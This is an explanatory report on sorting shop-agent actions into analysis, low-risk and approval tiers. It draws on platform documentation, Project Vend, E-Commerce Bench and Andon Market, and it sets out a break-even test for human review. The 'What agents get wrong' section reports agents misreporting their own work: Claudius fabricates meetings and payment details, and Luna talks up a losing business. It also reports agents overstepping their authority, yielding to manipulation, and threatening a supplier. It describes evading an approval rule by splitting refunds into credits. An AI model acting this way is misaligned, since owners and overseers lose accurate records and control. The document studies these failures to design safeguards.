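# Human approval tiers for AI agents that run online shops

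## What shop agents do and what the three tiers mean

A shop agent is an AI model that does multi-step work for an online shop by calling software tools, each of which performs a single operation, such as "issue refund" or "update price". Merchants use these agents to answer customers, refund orders, reorder stock, change prices and publish product pages. In Project Vend, the AI company Anthropic let one of its Claude models run a whole small shop in its office.

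Each of the three tiers sets how far the agent may take an action before a person looks at it. In the analysis tier, the agent may read data, report and draft, but it changes nothing. In the low-risk tier, it acts alone within fixed limits, and people check afterwards. In the approval tier, it prepares an action that runs only after a person accepts it.

### One request in three tiers

A hypothetical shop has 4,000 products and gets 500 orders and 40 refund requests a day. In late February the owner types one instruction to the agent, "clear the slow-moving winter stock". The agent reads the sales and stock records and finds 60 winter products that hardly anyone has bought in the past month.

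The agent writes a report listing the 60 products, the units left of each, and how many weeks the stock would last at the current sales rate. This is analysis-tier work. A mistake in the report can still mislead the owner, but the agent hasn't changed anything in the shop, and the owner can check the figures against the records before acting.

The agent notices that a wool scarf is tagged "summer", which keeps it off the winter sale page, and corrects the tag without asking. The shop has put tag corrections in the low-risk tier because a wrong tag does little damage and one click restores the old tag. An employee reviews the day's corrections the next morning.

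The agent also estimates that a parka priced at $120 would probably sell out by April at $84. Price cuts are in the approval tier here, so the agent prepares the change and stops. A software check called an approval gate holds the new price until the owner accepts or rejects it. Reviewing the proposal also lets the owner notice that the agent took "clear" to mean discounting the stock, when it could have meant bundling it, returning it to the supplier or giving it away.

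So a tier applies to an action, and one agent can work in all three tiers within a few minutes. Labeling a whole agent "low-risk" or "supervised" hides the difference between the scarf and parka examples. The tiers an assistant works in can also depend on the device. Sidekick, the assistant built into the admin pages of the shop platform Shopify, can prepare changes to a store on a computer or phone but only answers questions on an Apple Watch, according to Shopify's *Getting started with Sidekick*.

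Some actions belong in no tier because the agent may never take them. In the invented shop, these include changing the bank account that receives the shop's income, deleting order records and raising the agent's own spending limit. If these actions were in the approval tier, the owner could approve one with a single careless click. The owner rarely needs any of them, so doing them by hand takes almost no work.

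A merchant should be careful about copying this class from a platform's list of things its assistant "can't" do. Shopify says Sidekick can't share other merchants' private data, which is plainly a prohibition, and can't edit images within a theme, which looks more like a missing feature. Shopify also says Sidekick can't have conversations with customers, but that limit applies only to Sidekick. Shopify's *AI-powered tools* explains that merchants can turn on a separate Inbox agent that chats with shoppers.

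### Checking before, checking after, and handing over

A person checks the agent's work in both the low-risk and approval tiers, but the tiers differ in what can happen before the check. Suppose the agent makes a mistake at ten in the evening and an employee finds it at nine the next morning. If orders arrive evenly through the day, about 230 come in during those eleven hours. A wrong tag means that some of those customers didn't see a scarf, but if the mistake was the price of a parka, everyone who bought one has an order confirmation at the wrong price. Even after the employee corrects the price, the shop must either honour those orders or cancel them and apologise. A later check protects the shop only if somebody can undo the action and little happens in the meantime.

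The drawback of checking first is delay. The parka stays at $120 until the owner answers the request, so if the owner takes a week, the shop loses a week of the clearance season.

An approval also differs from a handoff. In an approval, a person decides only whether a proposed action should run, and the agent keeps the case. A handoff gives the whole case to a person, who then decides what to do. Suppose a customer writes that the parka arrived with a torn lining and that the agent had promised a free repair last week. This case needs a handoff, because someone has to read it from the start. If the agent instead proposed a $20 refund for approval, a reviewer who saw only "refund $20, damaged item" might well accept it, and nobody would ask whether the shop had promised a repair.

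DelightChat, which sells a support agent for online shops, has built roughly this rule into its product. According to DelightChat's *What your AI Agent can and can’t help with*, two kinds of conversation always go to the merchant's staff: a shopper reports a wrong, missing or damaged item, or a shopper says that an earlier answer from the agent was wrong. Someone who merely asks about the replacement policy still gets an answer from the agent. A good handoff also saves the person from starting cold. On the product page for Amazon's *Seller Assistant*, the marketplace's agent for merchants, a seller recounts that when the assistant can't fix a problem it writes up the case and routes it to the right team, so that opening a case takes him 30 to 45 seconds instead of 15 minutes. (Amazon chose the testimonial, so it illustrates the mechanism and says little about how often it works.)

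### Where graded automation comes from

The idea that automation comes in degrees is much older than shop agents. In 1978 Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank, engineers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, set out ten levels of sharing decisions between a human operator and a computer in a report on remotely operated undersea vehicles. Raja Parasuraman, Sheridan and Christopher Wickens revised the levels in 2000 in *A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation*. The table paraphrases their ten levels and adds the nearest shop tier for each.

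| Level | What the computer does | Nearest shop tier |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Offers no help | None |
| 2 | Offers a full set of options | Analysis |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | Analysis |
| 4 | Suggests one option | Analysis |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves | Approval |
| 6 | Allows a limited time for a veto, then acts | None |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person | Low-risk |
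| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only if asked | None |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if it decides to | None |
| 10 | Decides everything and ignores the person | None |

The approval tier ranks below the low-risk tier on this scale because an agent that waits for permission has less freedom than one that acts and reports. Moving an action "up" to approval therefore reduces the agent's autonomy. The boundary between levels 7 and 8 depends on people as much as on software. If the employee stops reading the morning list of tag corrections, the shop moves to level 8 even though its settings haven't changed.

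Level 6 has no counterpart among the three tiers, although a shop could easily build one. For example, the agent could lower the parka's price to $84 at noon unless somebody objects. But this treats silence as consent, which is a problem in a small shop where nobody is available to respond for much of the day.

Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens also split automation into four functions, each of which can have its own level: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and carrying it out. With the winter stock, the agent gathered and analysed the data with little human help for the report, the tag and the parka. The scarf and the parka differ in the last function, because the agent changes the scarf on its own but waits for the owner's approval before changing the parka.

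More recent scales deal with AI agents directly. In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025), Kevin Feng, David McDonald and Amy Zhang name five levels after the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. An agent that corrects tags on its own but asks before cutting prices would fall at about the approver level. They argue that autonomy is a design choice, separate from how capable the agent is. This applies to shops too, since a merchant can limit a very capable agent to reports and drafts. But their scale describes how a user and an agent work together overall, while a merchant has to decide about refunds and tags separately. The three tiers are a working convention for making those separate decisions. They are not an industry standard, and each large platform sets its own boundaries.

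### What the platforms do by default

Shopify has the strictest wording, saying that Sidekick is "never allowed to make changes to your shop without your approval". The merchant clicks "Apply" to put generated content into the store. Everything Sidekick does therefore falls into either the analysis tier or the approval tier.

Shopify has kept that sentence through several changes to the product. It already appeared in *Sidekick capabilities*, an older Shopify help page from when closing the chat window erased the conversation. Sidekick now has a memory and takes more initiative. According to Shopify's *Sidekick Pulse*, it puts up to five unrequested suggestions on the merchant's home page, and the merchant still approves each change. The assistant also continues long tasks in the background after the merchant closes the chat, according to Shopify's *Sidekick*, and notifies the merchant when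 the work is ready for review.

Automations are the one way around approving each change individually, and they are a legitimate one. Sidekick can build them in Flow, Shopify's tool for repetitive tasks, from a plain description. Modern Retail's *Marketplace Briefing* gives the example of a rule that tags every customer who places an order over $250. The merchant approves the rule once, and it then tags customers without further approval. Because that one approval allows a stream of low-risk-tier actions, the reviewer should judge the rule by everything it will do, not by the first customer it tags.

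Merchants can also connect outside assistants, such as ChatGPT and Claude, to a Shopify store, with permissions that decide whether the tool can only read data or also change it. Shopify states on its help page about these connections that it "doesn't review or approve actions that connected AI tools take on your behalf". The merchant is responsible for monitoring the store and for any incorrect changes a tool makes. Shopify advises checking before setup whether the tool asks for confirmation. The parka's price cut could therefore require approval through Sidekick but not through a connected assistant, because the approval promised for Sidekick's changes doesn't extend to other tools.

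Amazon started from a similar position but has since loosened it. According to PYMNTS's *Amazon Upgrades AI From Chatbot to Business Partner*, Amazon gave Seller Assistant the ability to act on 17 September 2025. Amazon announced that the assistant would "help take action with a seller's permission". In one of its examples, which is similar to the winter stock case, the assistant flags slow-moving products before they incur long-term storage fees and recommends which to leave alone, mark down or remove.

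A year later, Amazon added workflows, automations that keep running while the seller is logged out. Westmoreland (2026), an Amazon vice president, announced in *Amazon gives sellers an even smarter Seller Assistant and a new plugin* that workflows can carry out routine tasks such as restocking and price adjustments, within limits the seller sets and with a full record of what they did. Bensinger reported for Reuters, in *Amazon rolls out new agentic AI for third-party sellers*, that workflows are optional.

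Accounts differ on whether a person still approves each action. Rijo (2026), in *Amazon's Seller Assistant gains 24/7 pricing and restocking workflows*, reports that, according to Amazon, nothing happens without prior approval. NDTV Profit's *Amazon Upgrades Seller Assistant With AI Automation, Launches Plugin* reports that the workflows either recommend actions or take them, depending on the seller's permissions. Clubic's *Amazon laisse désormais une IA gérer une partie de la boutique* gives the most specific account, from an interview with Chris Jones, the director of Seller Assistant. Jones said that the seller sets the autonomy of each workflow, from recommendation to action, and that Amazon asks for approval of actions that affect the business "as a general rule", which leaves room for exceptions. Most likely, approval remains the default for consequential actions, and a seller can move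 some workflows into what amounts to the low-risk tier. Clubic adds that Amazon plans to allow more latitude as sellers' trust grows.

Jones also described a second AI agent that reviews the assistant's work and corrects errors along the way. This review may well reduce mistakes, but it isn't an approval, since no person accepts anything.

Shoplazza, a smaller shop platform, launched its agent Athena in May 2026. The headline on its product page, *Athena · Operations Agent for E-commerce*, is "Your store runs itself". In the page's questions and answers, the company promises that Athena will never make changes without asking. It says Athena shows a full preview of any create, edit or delete action and waits for confirmation. The wording in the launch release (Shoplazza, 2026) is slightly narrower, requiring confirmation for "critical actions", though the examples are again creating, modifying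 and deleting. A merchant who relies on the promise would do well to check that the preview appears for a minor edit, such as changing a tag.

### What approval costs the example shop

A merchant who reasonably follows three platforms in asking for approval of nearly everything may not have enough staff time to review the requests. In the invented shop, two people can each review requests for two hours a day. Each review takes two minutes of staff time and costs $1, so the shop can review at most 120 requests a day, for $120.

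Sending all 40 daily refund requests to approval would take 80 minutes, a third of that capacity. On the day of the winter clearance, 60 separate price cuts would take another two hours. That would leave 20 of the day's 120 places for supplier orders, product pages and anything else the agent prepares. If the agent also tidied the tags on all 4,000 products and a person approved each one, the reviews would cost $4,000 and use the shop's entire capacity for 33 days.

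The owner could instead approve the 60 price cuts as a single request. That costs $1, and if the reviewer still spends two minutes on it, each price gets two seconds of review.

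## What agents get wrong when they run a shop

The best-documented mistakes by a shop agent come from Project Vend, an office shop that Anthropic set up in San Francisco with Andon Labs, a company that tests AI systems for safety. The shop was a small refrigerator with baskets on top and an iPad for self-checkout. In the first phase, an agent based on Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran the shop for about a month in spring 2025. In a second phase, the agent got newer models, better tools and an AI manager that had to approve its financial decisions.

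### The first month of the office shop

According to Anthropic's *Project Vend*, the agent, nicknamed Claudius, received a starting balance, an instruction to make a profit and a warning that it would go bankrupt if the balance fell below zero. It decided what to stock, what to charge, when to reorder and how to answer customers, who were Anthropic employees messaging it on Slack. It could search the web, keep notes and change prices at the checkout. It could also email Andon Labs, whose staff filled the shelves for an hourly fee and, without telling Claudius, acted as the wholesaler. Anthropic mentions no limit on the discounts Claudius could give and no requirement that a person approve them.

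The shop lost money. The steepest drop came when Claudius bought many metal cubes and priced them below what it had paid. Tungsten cubes had become popular after one employee jokingly requested one, and Claudius quoted prices to eager customers without checking the cost. Employees also talked it into giving out discount codes and lowering prices it had already quoted. Some got items for free, from a bag of chips to a tungsten cube.

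An Anthropic employee asked Claudius why it gave staff 25% off when they made up 99% of its customers. Claudius called this an excellent point and announced a plan to eliminate discount codes, but within days it was offering them again. A merchant shouldn't treat an agent's promise to change as a fix. If the merchant wants to cap discounts at 10%, the checkout software has to block larger ones.

Claudius also got facts wrong. Customers paid it through the app Venmo, and for a time it told them to pay into an account it had made up. Anthropic doesn't say whether any money went to the wrong place. In the invented shop, a standard reply with a wrong payment detail could reach many customers overnight before anyone noticed.

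Claudius also reported events that never happened. It described a conversation about restocking with "Sarah" at Andon Labs, who didn't exist. When a real employee pointed this out, Claudius threatened to find another restocking service. The next morning it promised to deliver products in person, wearing a blue blazer. Its notes then recorded a meeting with Anthropic's security team that never took place, and Claudius used this meeting to explain its behaviour to the staff. The false note may trouble a merchant most, because somebody investigating a mistake would naturally start with the agent's notes.

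Some of Claudius's losses came from failing to act. A customer offered $100 for six cans of Irn-Bru, a Scottish soft drink that sells online for $15 a six-pack, and Claudius only said it would keep the request in mind. It also kept selling Coke Zero for $3 beside a refrigerator where employees could take the same drink for free. An approval gate can't catch these mistakes because it only holds actions the agent proposes.

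The customers were also unusual, because Anthropic's employees tried to make Claudius misbehave as soon as they could talk to it, which most shoppers don't do. Unlike fraudsters, who want money and keep quiet, the employees were joking and often told their colleagues what they had got away with. The office shop therefore shows which weaknesses an agent can have, but not how often they would cost an ordinary shop money. Anthropic published no count of correct and incorrect decisions, so readers can't calculate an error rate.

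### An AI manager that approved the finances

Anthropic's second *Project Vend* report (2025) describes many changes made over several months. Claudius moved to Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later 4.5. It got a system for tracking customers and orders, a web browser for comparing suppliers, and an inventory list that always showed what it had paid for each item. It could also send payment links so that customers paid before it ordered anything. The business expanded to New York and London, and a second agent, Clothius, took over T-shirts and other merchandise.

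Claudius still had no way to pay suppliers itself, so it had to check with a person before every purchase. Decisions about what customers paid went to an AI manager named Seymour Cash for approval. Cash set sales targets and told Claudius that all financial decisions needed Cash's approval and that nothing should sell at a margin below 50%.

After Cash arrived, the number of discounts fell by about 80% and the number of free items by half, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled. Cash rejected more than a hundred of Claudius's requests for lenient treatment of a customer, but approved roughly 89% of them overall.

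The rise in refunds may have cost the shop more than the fall in discounts saved. Suppose a shop gives 100 discounts of $5 and 20 refunds of $30 each month, for a total of $1,100. If discounts fall by 80% and refunds triple, the total rises to $1,900, with $100 in discounts and $1,800 in refunds. These amounts are invented. Anthropic doesn't publish the real ones, so the net effect of Cash's decisions is unknown, but it does note that a discount gives up part of a sale, while a refund or credit gives up all of it. Anyone who judges an approver by one kind of concession should check whether the others have grown.

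Cash made the same sort of mistake as Claudius, which is stronger evidence of a weak check than a high approval rate, since most of the requests could have been reasonable. Both ran on the same model, and Anthropic found that they shared many blind spots. It suspects that training models to be helpful made them decide like a friend who wants to be nice. A reviewer with different weaknesses might stop seven of an agent's ten bad proposals, while a copy of the agent might accept all ten for the same reason that the agent made them. Giving the copy a sterner job title changes its instructions, which had some effect here, but doesn't remove the shared weakness.

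An engineer asked Claudius to agree in advance on a price for a large quantity of onions in January. Cash welcomed the idea and drafted terms for 400 pounds at $0.65 a pound. The shop would pay the engineer the difference if the market price rose and collect it if the price fell. Neither agent noticed that the Onion Futures Act of 1958 bans such contracts in the United States. Another employee did, and Cash cancelled the plan.

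Merchants offered an AI reviewer, such as the second agent that checks the work of Amazon's Seller Assistant, can ask which model it runs on and which records it consults on its own.

### What made the office shop profitable

The business improved. The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI store makes money while debating eternal transcendence* describes Anthropic's chart as showing steady weekly profits from October 2025. Anthropic suggests that the shop may have started making money despite the manager.

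Anthropic counts forced procedures among the changes that helped most. Claudius now had to check the price and delivery time with its research tools before it answered a request for a new product. Its quotes became higher and its delivery estimates longer, but both were more realistic. Being able to see purchase costs made Claudius less likely to sell at a loss by accident. Clothius also helped, probably because it let Claudius concentrate on food and drink.

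Nobody can say exactly how much each change contributed, because Anthropic kept adjusting the setup without clear breaks between phases and didn't run a second shop without the manager for comparison. Even the 80% fall in discounts has other possible explanations. Better prompts also discouraged discounts, and employees had grown tired of asking for them. The newer models probably mattered too, but they were introduced alongside the other changes.

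The agents don't seem to have followed Cash's rule about margins for every product either. According to The Decoder, the most popular merchandise item, a stress ball, earned a little over 40%, but branded hats sold at a loss of about 50%. These figures may include sales from before the rule. A rule in a chat message works only if the agents remember and apply it.

The agents also remained easy to influence. When an employee reported shoplifting, Claudius tried to hire that employee as a security officer at $10 an hour, which is below California's minimum wage, although it had no authority to hire anyone. Another employee claimed, without evidence, that a whole department had voted on a name for the manager. Claudius believed the claim and, after more confusion, announced that a staff member called Mihir was the new CEO, so people had to restore Cash to the position.

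Anthropic later let Wall Street Journal reporters attack the system, and they were more successful than the staff had been. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) says the machine went bankrupt after the reporters manipulated it into giving away its entire stock. They were trying hard to break it, but a public shop can't keep out customers who do the same.

### A simulated year of online trade

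In *E-Commerce Bench*, Fan, Shen and colleagues (2026) had 18 models each run the same simulated business five times. Most of the researchers work at the Chinese e-commerce company Alibaba, whose Qwen models were among those tested. The product data come from Alibaba's marketplaces Taobao and Tmall.

The agent starts each run with ¥100,000 and has 365 days to operate up to four online stores at once. It bargains with suppliers, buys stock, sets prices, ships orders and handles returns. It has 18 tools, nearly all of which take up simulated working time. Income from a sale is held for nine days after shipping, and the agent must then withdraw it to the bank account it uses to pay bills. Of the 576 suppliers, 152 are fraudulent. Some inflate their prices, while others deliver too little or send defective goods. Fixed formulas determine what customers buy and what prices suppliers accept, and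 a language model only puts the suppliers' decisions into words.

GPT-5.6 Sol finished with an average of ¥1,431,000, and Qwen3.5-Plus with about ¥1,100. Ten runs, from four models, ended in bankruptcy. To find recurring mistakes, Fan and colleagues wrote ten mechanical tests and applied them all to the records of every run.

| Failure | How the test detects it | Runs | Recorded cost or extent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
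| Bankruptcy | Negative bank balance ten days in a row | 10 | The business ends |
| Avoidable overdraft | Negative balance that a withdrawal of earned money would have covered | 10 | 66 of 177 overdrawn days |
| Buying from a supplier that inflates prices or fees | Any spending with such a supplier | 32 | Every deal costs too much |
| Buying from a supplier that delivers short or defective goods | Any spending with such a supplier | 35 | Defective lots took 53.4% of all money paid to fraudulent suppliers |
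| Reordering from a fraudulent supplier | Two or more deals for the same item | 38 | 943 of 1,141 deals with fraudulent suppliers |
| Accepting the first price | Final price no better than the opening quote | 58 | 636 of 11,987 deals with honest suppliers |
| Rising prices on repeat orders | Prices drift upward more than a random ordering would | 44 of 88 tested | No total in yuan |
| Repeating research | Same catalogue or supplier query twice | 76 | 83 simulated minutes a run |
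| Late shipping at the start | Order cancelled in the first 14 days | 21 | 46 orders |
| Late shipping at the end | Order cancelled in the last 14 days | 11 | 115 orders, 7 of them through the final settlement |

One run by Qwen3.5-Plus shows how a series of purchases can ruin a business. The agent opened four stores on the first day and soon spent three fifths of its money on stock. Sales never caught up with its purchases. By April it was paying ¥251 a day to store 1,637 items, and by May the daily fee had reached ¥426. The bank balance went negative on 2 May and stayed negative until the run ended. A reviewer who saw the January orders one at a time, without the stock level or the rate of sale, might have approved every one.

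In another case, an approver who checked the agent's reason would have found it true. GPT-5.5 bought 12 smartphones from a supplier in July. In August it ordered 20 more at ¥740 each, citing a "clean return history". The records showed no returns, but the shop had sold only four of the phones, and buyers take three to seven days to send one back. Ten days later, half the units sold from that lot were being returned. An approver would have done better to ask how many phones had been with customers long enough to be returned.

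These losses didn't necessarily show up in the final result. GPT-5.6 Sol, the most profitable model, spent 18.48% of its purchasing budget with fraudulent suppliers, an average of about ¥689,000 per run, though some of that money bought usable goods. An owner who looked only at the year's profit would have had little reason to investigate.

Slow price drift is harder to see in a single request. To measure it, Fan and colleagues took the prices an agent had paid the same honest supplier for the same item and compared their actual order with random reshufflings. For 16 of the 18 models, the actual order was more expensive, which means the agents failed to keep good prices they had already obtained. The researchers suggest several possible causes, including lost context and little use of the memory tool, but the experiment can't separate them. In the invented shop, a candle might cost $4.00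 in March, $4.20 in May and $4.45 in July. July's price would look unremarkable to an approver unless the request also showed March's.

Nine of the models also changed their selling prices fewer than three times a year on average, although demand moved with the seasons and promotions.

The simulation's customers follow a formula, so they never argue for a refund, lie about a parcel or hold the shop to something the agent promised. About a quarter of its suppliers are fraudulent, which is probably more than most merchants face. Five runs per model is a small sample, especially for fraud, where results varied widely between runs of the same model. The agents also acted without human approval, so the benchmark can't show how many of these errors a reviewer would have stopped.

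### A shop with a lease and employees

Andon Labs has since given agents whole shops and cafés to run. Fortune (2026) describes a lead agent directing other agents that handle purchasing, customer messages and logistics, while people do the physical work. The shop with the most press coverage is Andon Market in San Francisco. Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026) reports that the founders signed a three-year lease at $7,500 a month and gave the agent, Luna, $100,000 and a corporate credit card. The shop opened on 10 April 2026, with Luna running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, according to Spider's Web's *Jedyny taki sklep na świecie. Żabka Nano przy tym się chowa* (2026).

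Luna ordered too much early on, as the title of Bloomberg's *An AI Agent Takes Over a Store and Orders Too Many Candles* (2026) indicates. It also bought 1,000 disposable toilet-seat covers for the staff toilet and then put them on sale, Spider's Web reports, citing the New York Times. Mistakes in the staff schedule closed the shop for several days.

In August, Luna dismissed an employee who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. It had forgotten the policy it wrote, according to Stan (2026), in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker*. Andon Labs keeps some decisions with people. It is the legal employer, and its team handles employment matters such as arranging pay when Luna cancels a shift, according to *У Сан-Франциско запрацював магазин, яким керує штучний інтелект*, bzh.life's summary of Bloomberg's reporting.

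Luna described the business more favorably than others did. *On Running a Real Business*, a post in the agent's voice from 13 days after the opening, says that revenue is growing. bzh.life puts the early loss at about $13,000. These can both be true, since a shop can lose money while its revenue grows. According to KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco*, Luna also predicted a profit within three months, which the founders thought unlikely. Five months after the opening, Slashdot summarized a local reporter's visit under a headline that included "No Customers" and "Losing Money Fast".

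Luna estimated that the shop needs to earn about $500 a day to break even. Rent is about $250 a day, and one employee working eight hours at $22 an hour costs another $176, which leaves $74 for all other costs. The estimate is plausible if it means $500 after paying for the goods, but far too low if it means $500 in sales. An approver should know which before relying on it.

Andon Market shows that errors like those of Project Vend can recur with a newer model and real money, but it is poor evidence of how an ordinary merchant would fare. The founders told Observer that they care more about testing the agent's abilities than earning a retail margin. Barmann (2026), in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*, sees no clear purpose in the shop beyond marketing the startup. Journalists also have more reason to report mistakes, such as an order for 1,000 toilet-seat covers,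 than sensible orders.

### Six types of error

The table sorts these mistakes by what someone would have to check to notice them. The types overlap, and one incident can involve several. Overreach is any action beyond what the agent was asked to do. A false report is an untrue statement about what the agent or someone else has done, such as the false reports of handoffs recorded in the Era benchmark. False reports have their own row because they can hide any of the other errors.

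| Error type | Recorded example | What would reveal it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wrong fact | Claudius told customers to pay into an invented Venmo account | The shop's own payment details |
| Wrong amount | Claudius priced metal cubes below cost; Luna ordered 1,000 toilet-seat covers | Purchase cost, stock on hand and rate of sale |
| Yielding to pressure | Employees talked Claudius into discounts and free items | The full conversation and the customer's earlier concessions |
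| Overreach | Claudius tried to hire a security officer | The original instruction and a list of the agent's powers |
| Slow drift | Agents in E-Commerce Bench paid more on repeat orders after winning better prices | The history of similar actions |
| False report | Claudius recorded a meeting with security staff that never happened | A record that the agent can't write or edit |

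## Sorting actions into tiers

A merchant first lists everything the agent can do, then sorts these actions by how much harm a mistake in each would cause.

### Listing what the agent can change

The merchant lists every setting that each of the agent's tools can change. For example, the simulated retail agent in τ²-bench, a test of AI agents on customer service tasks, has 15 tools, according to *Co-Evolving Acting and Forecasting for Language Agents* (2026). These include tools that look up an order, cancel it before processing, change its delivery address, return delivered items and transfer the customer to a person. An agent that also handles stock, prices and product pages needs a longer list.

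Assigning tiers by tool name is too coarse. An "update product" tool may change a tag, a description, a price and whether shoppers can see the product, so each of these changes needs its own entry in the tier list. The amount matters too. *Do I Need the Cloud?* (2026) assigns a risk tier to each call, meaning the tool together with the values the agent fills in, so a narrow lookup and a bulk export can land in different tiers. The *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) scores a whole agent on criteria such as reversibility and scale of harm. That may help a company compare its agents, but it gives a merchant a single score covering both tag changes and refunds.

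Two tools can also have the same effect. Tallam (2026), in *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*, describes a support agent that needs approval for large refunds but can also issue credits. The agent could then avoid approval for a $300 refund by issuing ten $30 credits. Tallam proposes attaching the approval rule to the ability to give away value, whichever tool the agent uses. Refunds, credits, discount codes and free replacements should therefore have the same mark on the merchant's list, so that one rule can cover their combined value.

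### Scoring an action

The merchant then scores each line on five criteria.

| Criterion | Question | Low score | High score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Possible loss | What could one mistake cost? | A wrong tag | A $2,000 supplier order |
| Reversibility | What remains after somebody undoes it? | An edited draft | A sent payment |
| Number affected | How many customers or products could the same mistake reach? | One order | The whole catalogue |
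| Public visibility | Who can see it or rely on it? | Staff | Every shopper |
| Time to notice | When would somebody find the error? | Within the hour | At the next stock count |

*When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026) offers starting values for reversibility from 0 to 1. Reading data scores 0, a deletion with a way to restore the data 0.70, an email to an outsider 0.80, a completed payment 0.90 and a permanent deletion 1. The researchers expect users to override these values where backups, logs or approval workflows change how easily an action can be undone. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) bases reversibility only on the action and how difficult or expensive it is to roll back in practice, so approval does not affect the score. This second approach suits a merchant who is still deciding which actions need approval.

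Averaging the five scores can hide the one that matters. Lonkar (2026), in *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition*, makes this point about software that reads invoices, where a high overall score can mask errors in the amounts. Deleting the shop's order records would score low on public visibility, but that shouldn't count in its favour.

A better use of the scores is to estimate the permanent loss in dollars. Suppose the agent puts an old return address in its standard reply. Three customers a day send a $40 item there, and four days pass before anyone notices. The shop has lost track of $480 worth of goods. If it gets half of them back, the permanent loss is $240.

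### When approval pays

Let p be the chance that an action is wrong and L the loss from a wrong one that nobody can undo. If the agent acts alone, the expected loss is p × L. Approval costs c per request, in staff time and delay. A reviewer with catch rate q stops that share of the wrong actions, so the expected cost with approval is c + p × (1 − q) × L. Approval is cheaper when

c + p × (1 − q) × L < p × L, which simplifies to **p × q × L > c**.

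Take p = 2%, q = 50% and c = $1. A hundred reviews cost $100. Two of the hundred requests are wrong and the reviewer stops one, so stopping that one has to save at least $100. The break-even loss is c ÷ (p × q), and it moves a lot when the assumptions change:

| Chance that the action is wrong | Catch rate 10% | Catch rate 50% | Catch rate 90% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5% | $2,000 | $400 | $222 |
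| 2% | $500 | $100 | $56 |
| 10% | $100 | $20 | $11 |

This condition adds one term to an old test. In the standard cost-loss model, which *Every pooling rule has its world* (2026) traces to work by Murphy in 1977, a case deserves review when its chance of being faulty exceeds the cost of review divided by the loss. That model assumes a review always prevents the loss. Lonkar allows for errors that remain after review and reaches the same condition as above.

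Merchants rarely know the error rate p, but they can check a sample of past actions. By a rule of thumb that Lonkar recommends, if n independent checks find no errors, p is at most about 3 ÷ n, with 95% confidence. So if a merchant checks 150 tag corrections and finds no errors, p could still be about 2%.

Delay can cost more than the reviewer's time. If a price cut waits until evening and the shop misses a sale worth $9 in profit, c is $10 and the break-even loss rises to $1,000.

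Reviewers also refuse correct actions. If f is the share of correct actions they refuse and F is the cost of each such refusal, requiring approval saves money when p × q × L > c + (1 − p) × f × F. If a reviewer refuses 5% of correct refunds, and each refusal costs $30 in further messages and lost goodwill, this adds an average of $1.47 per request and raises the break-even loss from $100 to $247. *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (2026) found in an environmental case study that passing cases to a reviewer raised overall accuracy only when the reviewer's own accuracy was above a threshold between 90% and 95%.

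The same researchers show that when more requests pass the test than staff can review, the cheapest policy is to review those with the largest expected saving. With the figures above, and ignoring false rejections, reviewing a supplier order with $2,000 at stake saves $19 after the cost of the review, and reviewing a $150 refund saves 50 cents. If staff have time for only one more review that day, they should review the supplier order.

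### When the reviewer misses most errors

An action can pass the test even though approval does little to protect the shop. For example, a supplier order might have $10,000 at stake, a 2% chance of being wrong and a reviewer who catches one error in ten. A $1 review then saves $20 on average, so the order easily passes. But the expected loss only falls from $200 to $180, because nine out of ten wrong orders still go through.

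A hard limit of $2,000 per order would stop all of them, whether or not the reviewer is attentive. The owner would have to place the occasional large order by hand. If that takes 15 minutes ten times a year, it costs $75 at the reviewers' rate, while approval would let through an expected $1,800 in losses. The owner makes mistakes too, but would have to be almost as careless as the agent for the limit to cost more than it saves. A hard limit or a ban is therefore the better choice when q is low and L is large.

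A low q often has a simple cause, such as a request that leaves out a fact the reviewer needs. Better information may then raise q, so a merchant should try that before giving up on approval. The 50% used here is an assumption, and assumptions of this kind strongly affect the results. *READY or Not* (2026) varied the assumed success of human review while leaving the agents' results unchanged, and found that this assumption, not the agents' capability, determined how much of the reliability range was reachable.

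Reviewing very small payments costs more than it can save, even if every payment is wrong and the reviewer catches them all. *Agentic Commerce Bench* (Srivastava and Paul, 2026) measured a median payment of $0.007 among agents that buy online services, so a $1 review costs 143 times the median payment. A cap on total spending, by contrast, costs nothing per payment.

### Never, then allow, then ask

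The merchant now turns the list into rules. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (Huang and Zhou, 2026) gives the order in which software should apply them: first the rules that forbid an action, which override all others, and then the rules that allow one. Any action that neither set covers goes to a person.

A case from τ²-bench, described in *LedgerAgent* (2026), shows why the software should check bans before other rules. A customer who paid for an order with a gift card wants to return a $989.70 tablet and have the money refunded to a Mastercard. The store's policy allows refunds only to the original payment method or to a gift card already in the customer's profile, so a software check blocks the refund. If the store also allowed automatic refunds for long-standing customers, and the software applied that rule first, the money could go to the Mastercard before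 the software checked the ban.

Sending unlisted actions to a person for approval protects the shop from gaps in the list. If an app update gives the agent a new tool, any action that uses it waits for approval until the merchant writes a rule. Under the break-even test, the merchant can allow a frequent type of request, within a limit, if reviewing it costs more than the review saves. Huang and Zhou warn that coarse categories block safe actions and that very fine ones become a burden to maintain.

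*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) covers 30 deployed agents, including four browser agents that ask for human approval only before high-risk steps such as logging in and paying.

### Twelve actions in the example shop

The table applies the procedure to the invented shop. Where a reason mentions an expected saving, p = 2%, q = 50% and c = $1. "Never" marks the actions that only the owner may take.

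| Action | Tier | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Report on sales and stock | Analysis | Changes nothing, and the owner can check the figures |
| Look up an order for the verified customer who placed it | Analysis | Exposes one order to the person it belongs to |
| Export all customers' names and addresses | Never | Nobody can recall leaked data, and the owner seldom needs the file |
| Correct the tag on one product | Low-risk | Costs little, and one click restores the old tag |
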